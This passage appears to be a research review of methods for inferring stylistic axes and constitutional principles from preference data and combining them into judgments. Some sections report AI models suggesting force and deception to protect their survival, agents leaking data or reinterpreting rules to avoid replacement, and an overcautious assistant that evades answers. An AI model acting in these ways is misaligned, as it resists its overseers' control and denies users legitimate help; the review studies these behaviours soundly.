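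The axis about comments in code passes VibeCheck's test even though it applied to only one prompt. Level of detail fails because each model gives the more detailed answer half the time, even though the answers always differ in detail. If users picked the more detailed answer on all ten prompts, VibeCheck would have discarded a perfect predictor of their choices.

To learn whether the axes matter to users, Dunlap and colleagues fit a logistic regression that predicts people's choices from the axis scores, and measure its accuracy on new pairs. The sign of each coefficient shows which end of the axis people tended to prefer. But VibeCheck sets no minimum for how well an axis must predict these choices. Dunlap and colleagues assume that the axes are relevant to users because they asked GPT-4o for differences that would be useful to know about. Their example of an irrelevant axis, frequent use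 of the letter "e", would pass both filters if one model used the letter more than the other. They also choose the final ten axes by how well these identify the models. The accuracy for preferences is therefore a fair measurement of the finished axes, but the search doesn't select axes to improve it.

### Differences that people had already found

Dunlap and colleagues checked the search against an earlier study in which 200 people read answers by humans and by GPT-3.5 to the same questions and described how the answers differed. VibeCheck's top ten axes matched eight of that study's ten findings, though some matches are loose. For example, an axis about disclaimers on the limits of advice counts as a match for the finding that GPT-3.5 refuses questions outside its knowledge. Three of the axes match the same finding, that GPT-3.5's answers are longer and more detailed, so the merging steps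 don't catch every duplicate.

VibeCheck missed that GPT-3.5 stuck closely to the question while people digressed, and that GPT-3.5 sometimes made up facts. Dunlap and colleagues attribute both omissions to the model that proposes the axes. Missing the made-up facts is more serious, because a model needs knowledge of the subject to recognise a false claim, but not to compare the tone of two answers. Axes found this way will tend to leave out accuracy even where accuracy determines which answer people choose.

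### Llama 3 on Chatbot Arena

The main experiment concerned why Llama-3-70b ranked close to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on Chatbot Arena, although models like GPT-4 often outperformed it elsewhere. People suspected that its style was responsible. Dunlap and colleagues obtained votes from comparisons of Llama with GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus. They used 839 votes to find the axes and fit the regressions, and another 839 for testing. As a baseline, they prompted GPT-4o to list ten common ways in which models differ, without showing it any answers. This fixed list includes assertiveness, formality, humour and conciseness.

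| Prompts | Axes | Identifies the model | Predicts preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | VibeCheck, one round | 68.7% | 60.0% |
| All | VibeCheck, three rounds | 80.3% | 59.3% |
| All | Fixed list | 72.1% | 61.1% |
| Science, mathematics and coding | VibeCheck, three rounds | 68.7% | 57.3% |
| Science, mathematics and coding | Fixed list | 65.9% | 58.4% |
| Writing and chat | VibeCheck, three rounds | 77.2% | 62.0% |
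| Writing and chat | Fixed list | 75.0% | 59.5% |

The paper's abstract says VibeCheck predicts the models' identity with 80% accuracy and human preference with 61%, and the introduction says it predicts preference better than the fixed list. The results for all prompts support the 80% figure but neither claim about preference, because the fixed list reached 61%, not VibeCheck. With 839 test votes, each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the methods are effectively tied. VibeCheck's lead on writing prompts is about seven votes.

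As their design would suggest, the extra rounds improved accuracy at identifying the model, by nearly 12 points between one round and three, but not accuracy at predicting preferences. Reading the answers did help VibeCheck find what is distinctive about Llama, which used more bold and italic text, gave more examples, joked more, and used "I", "we" and "you" three times as often as the other models. When a user asked whether the two of them would be "on squeaking terms" if the user were a mouse, Llama replied with more puns, while GPT-4 explained that they would find a way to communicate.

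Arena users tended to prefer answers with more formatting, more humour and less commentary on ethics. Llama's answers have all three traits, and Dunlap and colleagues think this may explain part of its high rank. Other studies of the Arena similarly found that refusals lost votes and formatting won them. But stylistic traits predict users' preferences with an accuracy of only about 60%, so many votes may have other explanations. For example, a model that uses bold text may win because its answer is correct.

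### Preference labels from judge models

Dunlap and colleagues also tried VibeCheck on three tasks without human preference data, using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges to label preferences. These results therefore concern the judge models' preferences, although the paper sometimes describes them as correlations with human preference.

Cohere's Command X and an older model, TNLG v2, had similar scores on a benchmark that included summaries of news articles, yet the judges preferred Command X's summaries 71% of the time. VibeCheck found that Command X wrote proper introductions and conclusions and covered more viewpoints, while TNLG's summaries read like bullet points. For mathematics, the researchers kept only questions that both GPT-4o and Llama-3-405b had answered correctly, so the difference in preference had to come from the explanation. The judges preferred GPT-4o 76% of the time.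 It used a formal tone and more mathematical notation, both of which correlated with winning, while Llama tended to use headings and over-explain simple steps. For photographs, GPT-4V wrote descriptions like scenes from a story, with moods and motives, while Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote literal ones. GPT-4V won 80% of the time.

When one model wins this often, a regression can predict preferences just by recognising that model's style. The last column of the next table estimates how accurate predictions based on this alone would be. It assumes that one guesses the author as accurately as the axes predict it, always picks the more successful model, and makes errors about authorship that are unrelated to preference.

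| Task | Winning model's share | Identifies the model | Predicts preference | Expected from identity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (human votes) | 50% | 80.3% | 59.3% | 50% |
| Summaries | 71% | 71.3% | 61.4% | 59% |
| Mathematics | 76% | 97.1% | 72.8% | 74% |
| Captions | 80% | 99.1% | 89.0% | 79% |

The 72.8% for mathematics is slightly worse than the result of always choosing GPT-4o's response, even though it is much higher than the 59.3% for the Arena. The mathematics axes describe how GPT-4o writes, but they don't show that the judges cared about any of those traits. On the Arena, Llama won half of the votes, so knowing the author doesn't help, yet the axes still did about nine points better than 50%.

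Captions also show a clear gain, but it is probably an artifact of the experiment. The researchers left out the images to save money, so the preference judges could hardly penalize a caption for inventing a mood. Their prompt also told them to consider creativity, depth and level of detail, which are close to the axes that VibeCheck then found. Judges following these instructions would produce this result whether or not people like poetic captions.

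### How preferences for style vary with the task

Style predicted Arena votes less well for science, mathematics and coding than for writing, and Dunlap and colleagues suggest that factual accuracy matters more to people who ask technical questions. Some preferences also reverse between writing and technical prompts, for which Dunlap's doctoral thesis, *So What's the Vibe?* (2026), reports the weights of the fixed axes separately. On writing prompts, people tended to choose answers with more detail, humour and emotion. Answers with more of these qualities tended to lose on technical prompts, where logical rigour mattered more.

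This comparison depends on the fixed list. VibeCheck's own searches produced different axes for the two kinds of prompt, including error handling for technical prompts and narrative creativity for writing, so nobody can compare their weights across tasks. (The individual weights are also uncertain, with about 350 technical votes and 280 writing votes to fit ten of them.)

Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, studied three tasks with human preferences: summaries of Reddit posts, answers to questions on an academic forum, and answers that draw on documents. They chose from a list of 13 factors, such as length, fluency, the number of facts, and whether an answer addresses the core question. For each factor, they counted the pairs in which the preferred response had more of it ($C$), the pairs in which it had less ($D$), and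 ties ($T$):

$$\text{factor score} = \frac{C - D}{C + D + T}$$

This is calculated the same way as separability, but with people's choices in place of the models' names. If there are no ties, a score of 0.6 means the preferred response had more of the factor in 80% of pairs.

For summaries, people cared most about whether the text kept the original post's intent (0.60) and its level of formality (0.59), and they tended to reject summaries with many new words (−0.17). On the academic forum, answering the core question mattered most, but its score was only 0.25, so no single factor dominated. For answers based on documents, people also wanted the core question answered and disliked claims that the sources didn't support.

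Some of these factors can only matter for certain tasks, since an answer can't preserve a source's intent if it has no source. The three datasets also differ in who made the choices and what they chose between, so the task may not explain all of the variation. Oh and colleagues scored each factor separately, so overlapping factors, such as length and the number of facts, can each appear to explain the same choices.

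They also compared people with models. When they asked GPT-4o to write summaries that would deserve scores from 1 to 5, those written for higher scores were almost always longer, with a factor score of 0.98 for length. GPT-4o's ranking of the factors was much closer to people's when it judged existing summaries (a correlation of 0.82) than when it wrote its own (0.16). This gives some support to VibeCheck's use of GPT-4o to label summaries, though GPT-4o still disagreed with people on about a fifth of the pairs.

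Dunlap's thesis also measures the influence of style in votes on models that can read images. The data come from VisionArena, a collection of 230,000 conversations. To separate style from the strength of the models, the analysis adds style features to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models. The term $z_k$ is the difference between the responses on style feature $k$, such as length or the number of headings, and $\gamma_k$ is the weight of that feature. VibeCheck's regression has no $\beta$, so its style weights can also reflect differences in model strength.

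After this adjustment, rankings changed most for captions, humour and prompts in Vietnamese. Dunlap suspects that captions are easy enough for most models to get right, so users vote on style. Users voted "both bad" in only 11% of caption comparisons, compared with 31% for homework and 29% for coding, which supports this explanation. It is plausible but incomplete, because creative writing had the second-lowest share, at 14%, and its rankings weren't among those that changed most. Some of the category rankings are based on fewer than 100 votes.

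Dunlap also tested the number of named people, places and things in a response. Users valued this kind of specificity more for questions about diagrams and for identifying what an image shows than for captions and homework. A developer who turned this result into the principle "choose the more specific response" would have to state which tasks it applies to.

### Axes and principles compared

| | Stylistic axis | Principle |
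|---|---|---|
| What it describes | How two models' answers differ | What people choose, or say they want |
| Better pole | Not named | Named in the wording |
| Scope | One pair of models on one set of prompts | Any comparison to which it applies |
| Test of success | Judges agree on it, it separates the models, and it helps predict choices | A judge model that applies the list reproduces people's choices |
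| Typical use | Choosing between models, explaining a ranking | Judging or training models, auditing preference data |

The contrast is clearest when a method infers the principles from raters' choices. Inverse Constitutional AI tells the language model that proposes principles which response the rater picked, whereas VibeCheck gives its proposer only the two responses. Inverse Constitutional AI then ranks a principle by how often it favors the response the rater chose minus how often it favors the other one. VibeCheck's separability score uses the same subtraction, but with the response written by model A in place of the one the rater chose. In the table of invented axes, level of detail was useless for telling the models apart, but "choose the more detailed response" would have ranked first in a constitution.

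A stylistic axis doesn't specify which end is better, which is an advantage for someone choosing a model. Given an axis from formal to friendly, a bank can prefer the formal end and a games company the friendly end, and neither needs to know what Arena visitors like on average. A developer training a model needs more than the axis, because they have to pick a direction.

A general principle can also apply to models released after the ones people were comparing when they chose it. VibeCheck's axes for Llama 3 and GPT-4 are of little use for comparing the models a company would choose between in 2026, and anyone who wants to compare a new pair has to run the search again. Running it twice on the same pair can give different axes, as Dunlap and colleagues acknowledge.

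An axis can pass two of its three tests without being related to preferences, while an inferred principle is tested only on whether it helps reproduce people's choices. But that test uses a judge model, which has its own biases about which answer is better. VibeCheck's regression uses only a pair's scores on the axes, so it can't draw on a general judgment of which answer is better, though the judges that produce the scores may still make mistakes.

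### Where the distinction blurs

Many inferred principles are about style. In the bias audit by Findeis and colleagues, a rule such as the one about numbered lists would work equally well as an axis without the instruction to select. An axis becomes a rule once a regression gives it a sign. If the coefficient for humour is positive and two responses are level on every other axis, the regression picks the funnier one, as would a judge model following the principle "choose the funnier response".

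Oh and colleagues made this conversion in a small experiment. They found factors that a judge model weighted very differently from people, then described one of them in the judge's prompt. On 200 pairs of summaries, one model's agreement with people rose from 52.9% to 57.8%, and another's from 65.1% to 66.4%. Describing a random factor instead changed agreement by less than one percentage point. The gains are about ten pairs and three pairs, so they show that a measured difference can work as an instruction, but not how well.

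Turning a stylistic axis into a principle is risky when the evidence comes from one pair of models. VibeCheck found that a friendlier tone was associated with winning when Llama 3 faced GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus on the Arena. In the bias audit, Arena users tended to choose against the more casual and friendly response. Both results can be right, because the audit covered other models, tested friendliness without adjusting for anything else, and used a rule that combined friendliness with casualness. But a developer who read only one of these results might write a principle into a constitution, such as "choose the friendlier response", that the other result contradicts.

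### A fair comparison

The published accuracies don't show that principles predict preferences better than stylistic axes. With a constitution, GPT-4o matched 68.5% of the original AlpacaEval choices, while VibeCheck's axes predicted about 60% of the Arena votes. But the AlpacaEval choices were the majority verdicts of four raters, which are less noisy than single votes, and GPT-4o also did better on them without any constitution. The Arena votes compared models of nearly equal popularity, where prediction is hardest. Even within VibeCheck, the axes didn't always add the most on the tasks with the higher accuracies.

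A fair test would apply both methods to the same human choices, from many pairs of models and several kinds of task. Researchers would use one part of the prompts to propose axes and principles, another to fit weights and a third for testing. The same language model would propose ten axes and ten principles, and the same judges would score every pair of responses on all twenty statements as 1, −1 or 0. The judges would consider one statement at a time, with the responses in both orders, and would not see the human choices or the models' names. The same kind of regression, with a term for each model's strength, would then predict the choices from each set of scores.

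The blind scoring matters because Prolific found that features that seem to explain a known choice can fail to predict an unknown one. It would also make sense to include simple baselines: length alone, the fixed list, the models' strengths alone, a default judge, and a list of irrelevant statements. A reward model would be another useful baseline if there are enough data to train it, though Findeis and colleagues found that one fine-tuned on their small samples did worse than a constitution.

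This design would still confound what the proposer sees with what it writes. VibeCheck's proposer doesn't see which responses people chose, and its axes don't say which pole is better, as a principle does. Testing four versions would separate these differences, with the proposer either seeing the choices or not, and writing either axes or rules. (A proposer that can't see the choices would have to guess which pole people prefer.) If axes written with the choices in view predicted as well as the rules did, the advantage of principles would come from the information used to write them and not from their form. A simpler, related change would be for VibeCheck's later rounds to study the pairs whose preference it predicted wrongly, instead of the pairs whose author it misidentified.

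The test would need more data than VibeCheck had. If two methods disagree on a fifth of the test pairs and one is truly two percentage points more accurate, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level would take about 3,900 test pairs. That is more than four times as many as in the Arena experiment. Researchers should also keep some tasks and some models out of the first two parts. A principle that people hold in general should still predict choices on those tasks and models, but there is no reason to expect this of an axis that only describes how two particular models write.

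## Experiments on general and specific principles

A principle can be as narrow as "don't give financial advice" or as broad as "do what's best for humanity". Researchers can't tell whether narrow or broad principles work better by comparing ones inferred from existing choices, because those also differ in subject, wording and coverage. In an experiment, they can write the principles themselves, apply different ones to the same pairs of responses, and attribute any difference in results to the principles.

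### One broad principle

Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, tested whether an assistant could learn to behave well from roughly one instruction, to do what's best for humanity. They were concerned with faults that human feedback hadn't removed, such as expressing a desire for power. When they asked one of Anthropic's models how it would protect something essential to its survival, its suggestions included force and deception.

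Kundu and colleagues' specific principles covered five traits: stated desires for power, self-preservation and self-replication, a tendency to seek risk, and insistence on having an identity. Each trait had four principles, such as choosing the response that "indicates less of a desire for power and control". A language model wrote nearly 20,000 questions per trait, and a small assistant model answered each question twice. A judge model with 175 billion parameters then compared the two answers using one of the trait's four principles, drawn at random. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons.

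They then had the judge compare the same answers using the broad principle, which was nine wordings of one idea, such as choosing the response that is "less risky for humanity in the long run". Because the answers were the same, any difference between the two reward models comes from the principles. They also used the broad principle to train another reward model on 97,706 questions about a wider range of traits.

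The main test used nine sets of about 1,000 questions, each with a harmless and a risky answer, and counted how often a reward model scored the harmless one higher. The specific principles did slightly better on average, though the broad principle nearly matched them on some traits. The broad principle did worst on insistence on an identity, where the harmless answer scored higher about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait has little obvious connection to the good of humanity, so a developer who wants to discourage it would need to mention it explicitly in a principle.

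The order reversed on more ordinary kinds of harm. On 500 pairs of responses where four crowdworkers had all agreed which was less harmful, both reward models based on the broad principle beat the one based on specific principles. The version with the wider range of questions also beat a reward model trained on human preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. The specific principles address only five traits, so they give a judge little guidance on other harms, all of which the broad principle covers.

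Applying the broad principle also seemed to require a capable model. With the same training data, reward models of up to 52 billion parameters had trouble recognising most of the traits, and performance jumped at 175 billion. The smaller models did recognise ordinary harm fairly well. These are 2023 models, so the threshold is weak evidence about current models of the same size.

Kundu and colleagues next used reinforcement learning to train one assistant on the broad principle and human preferences for helpfulness, and another on the same helpfulness data and Anthropic's earlier principles about harm. Crowdworkers found the assistant trained on the broad principle about as helpful as the other and nearly as harmless. It also expressed less desire for power or survival. A third assistant, trained on the broad principle without the helpfulness data, became evasive and often opened its answers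 with "I am not designed to".

This stage gives weaker evidence about generality. The researchers didn't train an assistant on the specific principles about the five traits, so they compared a broad principle with principles written for other harms. The assistants trained on the broad principle also tended not to express preferences about anything, and nearly always answered "No" when asked whether they would make various statements about politics, religion or ethics. An assistant that claims no preferences won't claim to want power either, so it may have learned reticence more than concern for humanity.

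The results also depend on the wording of the principles, which Kundu and colleagues say they chose somewhat arbitrarily. Two of the nine broad wordings contrast humanity's good with the AI's own interests, a contrast close to the traits being tested. Among the specific principles, one favours "greater belief in the continuity of identity" and another favours not implying that an AI has a persistent identity, so a judge could give opposite verdicts on the same pair of responses depending on which principle it applied.

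Kundu and colleagues see a potentially huge problem in letting an AI decide what is good for humanity, since its interpretation will depend on its training data and the culture behind it. Caputo adds that a very general principle may be harder to understand than a detailed one, because people can't predict how a model will apply it.

### Selecting principles before training

Training a model on every candidate constitution would be expensive, so *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to compare many principles before training.

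1. Collect. The researchers gathered 495 statements, including Anthropic's constitution, Kundu and colleagues' nine wordings, public contributions to Collective Constitutional AI, and items from a psychological theory of human values. They reduced these to 185, mainly by keeping only the public statements with the most and the least agreement.
2. Rewrite. A language model turned each statement into the form "The assistant should..." and then into "Choose the response that...". The researchers checked the results by hand and corrected about one in nine.
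3. Apply. A judge model, Llama-3-8B, used each principle to choose between two responses in 1,800 conversations for which the human choice was known. This produced 333,000 verdicts.
4. Select. A statistical method reduced the 185 principles to a short list with less repetition.

The last step borrows from the design of personality questionnaires, where researchers look for questions that measure the same thing. Kyrychenko and colleagues made a table with a row for each conversation and a column for each principle, and entered a 1 wherever the principle favoured the response the human chose. Two principles with similar columns tend to favour the same responses. The researchers linked the principles in a network, with stronger links between more similar ones, and used an algorithm to divide the network into groups. They repeated this on 500 random resamples of the data. After removing near-duplicates,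 they kept the principles that almost always landed in the same group and had strong links to others, which left 14 of the 185.

The method can also work without human choices, because a researcher can record which response best matches each principle and look for principles that match the same responses. But it keeps principles based on how they relate to one another, regardless of whether they are good. The 14 principles include two that the researchers call "Risk Embrace" and "Influence Maximization", so someone still has to decide which principles an AI should follow. The method also misses some duplicates. When the researchers applied it to Anthropic's 58 principles, it kept 15, including four about not offending people from non-Western or less wealthy cultures.

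### Wording and agreement with people

On average, the 185 principles matched the human choice in 57.8% of conversations. One of the vaguest, "Choose the response that provides the better answer", did especially well in conversations about helpfulness, matching 68.5% of choices. It gives the judge almost no guidance, so the judge can use its own preferences, like the default judge in Inverse Constitutional AI. The principles with the lowest overall agreement were about not building a relationship with the user (51.1%), not giving medical advice (51.3%) and not giving financial advice (51.3%). Such principles are irrelevant to most conversations, but the judge had to choose a response anyway.

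Two of the researchers also labelled each principle's wording as positive or negative, depending on whether it described what a response should contain or what it should avoid. They then labelled whether the principle named a trait, meaning a lasting quality such as reliability, or a behaviour, such as giving advice. In a regression, the odds of matching the human choice were 1.27 times as high for positive principles as for negative ones, and 0.95 times as high for traits as for behaviours.

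Kyrychenko and colleagues describe the first result as a 27% higher likelihood of matching, but the 27% is an increase in the odds rather than the probability. If a negative principle matched 55% of choices, an otherwise similar positive one would match about 61%. The difference between traits and behaviour is only about one percentage point.

Even the six-point difference may not come from the wording. The regression compared different principles, not the same principle in two forms, and negative principles may more often concern subjects that rarely come up. A better test would write every principle both ways. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes such pairs for studying what people endorse, with the example of "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users". (These aren't quite equivalent, since an AI could avoid deceiving users by saying nothing.)

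Kyrychenko and colleagues used the human choices in PRISM's conversations about values and controversial subjects as evidence of what people find harmless. But PRISM participants scored how good each answer was overall, so their choices don't reflect harmlessness alone.

### Which principles the trained models followed

Kyrychenko and colleagues then fine-tuned two versions of a Llama-3-8B model on 11,230 conversations from Anthropic's harmlessness data, one with all 58 of Anthropic's principles and one with the selected 15. To measure how well each version followed a principle, they had a judge model use that principle to compare the version's answers with the original model's answers to the same 300 prompts. The table shows how often each fine-tuned version won for some of the principles.

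| "Choose the response that..." | Wording | Trained on 58 | Trained on 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| is least threatening or aggressive | Negative, trait | 62.7% | 63.3% |
| is most harmless, helpful, and honest | Positive, trait | 57.7% | 58.0% |
| is least racist, sexist or discriminatory | Negative, trait | 34.7% | 33.0% |
| is the most helpful, honest, and harmless | Positive, trait | 33.7% | 32.0% |
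| answers in a friendly, acceptable manner | Positive, behaviour | 25.7% | 23.3% |
| puts humanity's good above the assistant's interests | Positive, behaviour | 24.7% | 24.3% |
| Average of all 58 principles | | 45.5% | 45.9% |

The researchers conclude that fine-tuned models follow negative principles well and positive ones poorly, the reverse of what they found for agreement with people. The table supports this only in part, since the models did poorly on the principle about racism and sexism, which is negative. A more troubling result is that, according to the judge, training on a constitution made the models slightly worse at following it on average.

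Two of the principles list the same three adjectives in different orders, yet their win rates differ by 24 points or more, which chance can't plausibly explain with 300 prompts. The judge probably gave more weight to the first adjective, and training on harmlessness data had probably improved the answers more in harmlessness than in helpfulness. A win rate therefore depends heavily on how the judge interprets the principle's wording, as well as on the model's answers.

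The researchers had checked the judge on 50 examples they wrote to test particular principles. It picked the intended response 90.0% of the time with the right principle and 77.1% of the time with a principle written for a different question. They say the second figure is high because many principles also applied to the other questions. The judge may also have preferred the intended responses regardless of the principle.

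A model that follows a principle can still have a win rate near 50% if it followed the principle just as well before training. In *MedConstBench* (2026), a test of ten models under four constitutions for medical ethics, scores for beneficence (doing good for the patient) started high and barely changed, while scores for autonomy and justice started lower and changed most. But following the principle equally well before training can't explain a win rate of 25%, which means the judge usually thought the original model's answer fit the principle better.

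In other tests, however, both fine-tuned versions resisted misuse and attempts to bypass their safeguards better than the original model, without losing general knowledge or mathematical ability. The version trained on 15 principles did about as well as the one trained on 58. But the researchers didn't train a version on the same conversations with an irrelevant constitution, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the principles.

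Predicting human choices and guiding a model are separate tests of a principle. The rule against financial advice predicts almost nothing about human choices in ordinary conversations, but a model could follow it reliably, and a company might need it to. The principle "provide the better answer" predicts choices about helpfulness quite well but gives a model almost no instruction.

### Newer experiments on specificity

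Two later experiments trained models on more and less detailed guidance. In *Domain-Specific Constitutional AI* (2025), Lyu, Song and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on either four vague principles about mental health or four specific ones. For example, the vague list included "Ensure access to critical resources", while the specific list named the US crisis line, 988. Trained evaluators gave answers to 100 questions a score out of 50. The average was 13.7 without a constitution, 18.3 with the vague principles and 24.1 with the specific ones.

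The score fell to 19.5 when the researchers used vague wording only for the principles about crisis resources and professional help, which removed four-fifths of the advantage. But two of the five scoring guidelines concerned critical situations and crisis resources, so the specific principles gave the model some of the evaluators' criteria. The result is good evidence that naming a desired behaviour makes a small model more likely to show it, but weaker evidence about larger models, which Kundu and colleagues found to be much better at using a broad principle.

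In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen models with 32 billion parameters on synthetic documents that discuss each model's rules, then fine-tuned them on example conversations. They then tested each model as a company's email agent that learns it may be replaced and can prevent this by harmful means, such as leaking data.

One experiment compared three sets of guidance with the same five core rules. The first contained only the rules, the second added the reasons behind them, and the third added many detailed subrules and was as long as the second. Both additions reduced harmful behaviour. The reasons were more effective at preventing the models from reinterpreting a rule to justify harm, for instance by treating their own deletion as an irreversible action that the rule forbids. The older model misused rules in this way 20% of the time with the rules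 alone, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. For the newer model, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

Detail therefore helped, but an explanation of the same length was at least as useful against this kind of misuse. In a more direct test of generality, concrete guidance did better than general principles such as "behave like an ethical human", according to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why those values matter*. This agrees with Kundu and colleagues' results on specific traits, though the study covered one kind of misbehaviour and didn't test whether the effect lasts through reinforcement learning.

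All these experiments used only one or a few models and a small number of wordings, and much of the training signal came from language models. The order of three adjectives mattered so much in C3AI that a result for one broad wording may not hold for another. Clifford and colleagues also found that judge models often disagree about which response a fixed principle favours. Other comparisons of trained models provide less evidence about generality because their principles differed in subject as well as breadth. This was true of the public constitution and Anthropic's, and of the grounded and inferred lists in *Beyond Preferences*.

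Anthropic has meanwhile replaced its list of standalone principles with *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which contrasts clear rules and decision procedures with cultivating good values and judgement. In announcing the document, Anthropic explained that the earlier list gave models instructions without reasons, and that models need to apply broad principles in new situations. It also acknowledged that specific rules can make a model's behaviour more predictable. Li and colleagues' results support giving reasons, but their models also received specific rules, so the results don't show that a model could do without them.

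## Whether a list of principles determines a choice

Anyone applying a list of principles has to decide how to use them together. Constitutional AI draws one principle at random for each comparison, while Inverse Constitutional AI gives a judge model the whole list and lets it resolve conflicts. Clifford and colleagues argue that a constitution is therefore not yet a decision rule. A list of principles doesn't specify which principle prevails when two conflict, when each one applies, or how much correctness is worth giving up for brevity.

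They divide the work into three roles. A "discoverer" proposes principles that could explain a set of choices. An "annotator" (here a language model, not a human rater) applies each principle separately to a pair of responses and votes for A, B or "not applicable". An "executor", which this report calls a combination rule, turns the principles or the annotator's votes into one choice. The same language model often fills all three roles, which makes the executor easy to overlook.

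### Three principles and three combination rules

The two answers about dense bread show why the combination rule matters. Response A gives one short instruction, and response B lists several causes. Suppose three principles apply. The table gives invented figures for how accurately each has matched past choices.

| Principle | Accuracy | Favours | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the more concise response | 60% | A | 0.41 |
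| Choose the response that tells the user what to do next | 58% | A | 0.32 |
| Choose the response that considers more possible causes | 72% | B | 0.94 |

Majority vote picks A, by two votes to one. Priority vote, which follows the most accurate principle that applies, picks B.

A third rule weights each vote by the log-odds of its accuracy $p$, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Adding these weights is the best way to combine the votes if the principles make their mistakes independently and A and B were equally likely to win beforehand. B wins by 0.94 to 0.73, which corresponds to a 55% chance that the rater prefers B. If the two principles that favour A had accuracies of 65% and 62%, their total would be 1.11 and A would win.

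The votes probably aren't independent, since concise answers often get straight to an instruction. If so, the two votes for A partly count the same evidence twice, and the argument for B is stronger than the totals suggest. The text of the principles contains none of this information, so two developers could adopt the same three sentences and train their models to give opposite answers.

### What happens when only the combination rule changes

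Clifford and colleagues measured how much this matters using human choices from PRISM, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena. For each dataset, they used 520 to 800 comparisons to find principles and 128 to 400 others for testing. They ran each of six language models (two versions of GPT-4o, two small versions of GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.1) on all three datasets, which gave 18 set-ups. Each constitution had 30 principles.

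The table shows average reconstruction accuracy on the test comparisons. The last column is for ICAI+, their refined method of finding principles.

| Combination rule | Original principles | ICAI+ principles |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model reads the whole list | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Many small decision trees combined | 61.3% | 64.6% |
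| One decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

With the original principles, the judge model and majority vote made the same choice in only 73.4% of comparisons. When they disagreed, exactly one of them matched the rater. Since the judge was 3.8 points more accurate overall, it must have been right and majority vote wrong in about 15% of all comparisons, and the reverse in about 11%. The judge was therefore right in only about 57% of the disagreements.

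Clifford and colleagues think the judge does better because it adds its own criteria and uses its background preferences to resolve conflicts. Their prompt leaves room for this, since it asks which response is "better overall" and tells the judge to consider how well each follows the principles. They don't report a run without a constitution, which would have measured the judge's own contribution.

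Two other details of the experiment may have favoured the judge. The judge's prompt has a separate place for the user's request, and the prompt for applying single principles doesn't, so the judge may have had more information. The researchers also chose the 30 principles that gave majority vote the highest accuracy on the training data. Majority vote's accuracy fell from 69.5% on that data by almost nine points on new comparisons, whereas the judge's fell by two. In a separate comparison, with slightly different averages, choosing principles by their individual scores instead raised majority vote's test accuracy from 61.5% to 62.7%.

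### Why a small tree can't count votes

The single decision tree did worst, although in theory a tree can represent any rule for combining the principles. Each step in the tree tests one thing, such as which response principle 4 favours, and each path ends at a leaf, which gives the final choice.

Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree needs an enormous number of leaves to reproduce majority vote exactly. Suppose there are $d$ principles, where $d$ is odd, and each votes for A or B. Before the tree can safely choose A, it must have seen $(d+1)/2$ votes for A, because otherwise all the remaining votes might go to B. That leaves at most $(d-1)/2$ votes open, so one leaf can cover at most $2^{(d-1)/2}$ patterns of votes. A wins under $2^{d-1}$ patterns in total, and the tree therefore needs at least

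$$\frac{2^{d-1}}{2^{(d-1)/2}} = 2^{(d-1)/2}$$

leaves for A alone. With 31 principles, that is 32,768. Priority vote needs only $2d+1$ leaves, or 63, even when principles can abstain, because the tree can stop at the first principle that applies.

A tree small enough to read will therefore tend to follow a few principles in order and ignore the rest. This fits the results with the ICAI+ principles, where the learned trees matched priority vote in 95.5% of comparisons but majority vote in only 83.7%. The proof covers only exact copies of majority vote, so a small tree could still approximate it when the vote isn't close. Even so, a readable tree may misrepresent people who weigh many small considerations.

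### How often principles conflict

The choice of combination rule matters only when principles conflict. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) divides comparisons into three kinds. Principles are in consensus if at least one favours a response and none favours the other, in conflict if two favour different responses, and indifferent if none favours either. In its experiments, GPT-4o applied the 21 seed statements from Collective Constitutional AI to two datasets of human preferences about safety, Anthropic's harmlessness data and PKU-SafeRLHF. Principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of the pairs.

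That is less than one might expect from 21 principles, but GPT-4o was allowed to answer that neither response followed a principle more closely. Clifford and colleagues told their annotators to choose a response even when uncertain, which probably produced more conflicts. How often principles conflict therefore depends partly on how readily the annotator abstains.

Buyl and colleagues also estimate which principles a person puts first when principles conflict. For each pair of principles, they count how often the person sides with one over the other. They then fit a Bradley–Terry model to these counts, which gives each principle a score, called its priority weight. If someone sides with "be helpful" over "refer to experts" in 70% of conflicts, the weight of "be helpful" is 0.85 higher. If the same person sides with "refer to experts" over "be concise", also in 70% of conflicts, the model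 predicts that they will side with "be helpful" over "be concise" 84% of the time.

Weights like these would add some of the information a plain list lacks, and a developer could publish them with the principles. But a single weight for expert referral can't describe someone who ranks it first in medical conversations and last in conversations about cooking. Weights also don't help when no principle favours either response.

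### Rewriting principles with ICAI+

With a better list, the choice might depend less on the rule for combining principles. ICAI+ tests each candidate principle on up to 100 training comparisons and drops it early if it applies to too few of them (less than 2% to 4%) or its accuracy is too low (usually below 55%). If its accuracy is between that minimum and a higher threshold, usually 65%, a language model uses examples of its successes and failures to rewrite it, often by adding an exception.

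On AlpacaEval, the original method produced principles such as choosing the response with "more specific hashtags". ICAI+ produced one that favours concrete details about features, except when the user asks for brevity or a simple format. In a separate test that used ten principles at a time, rewritten principles predicted choices better than ones that had passed the filter but had not been rewritten.

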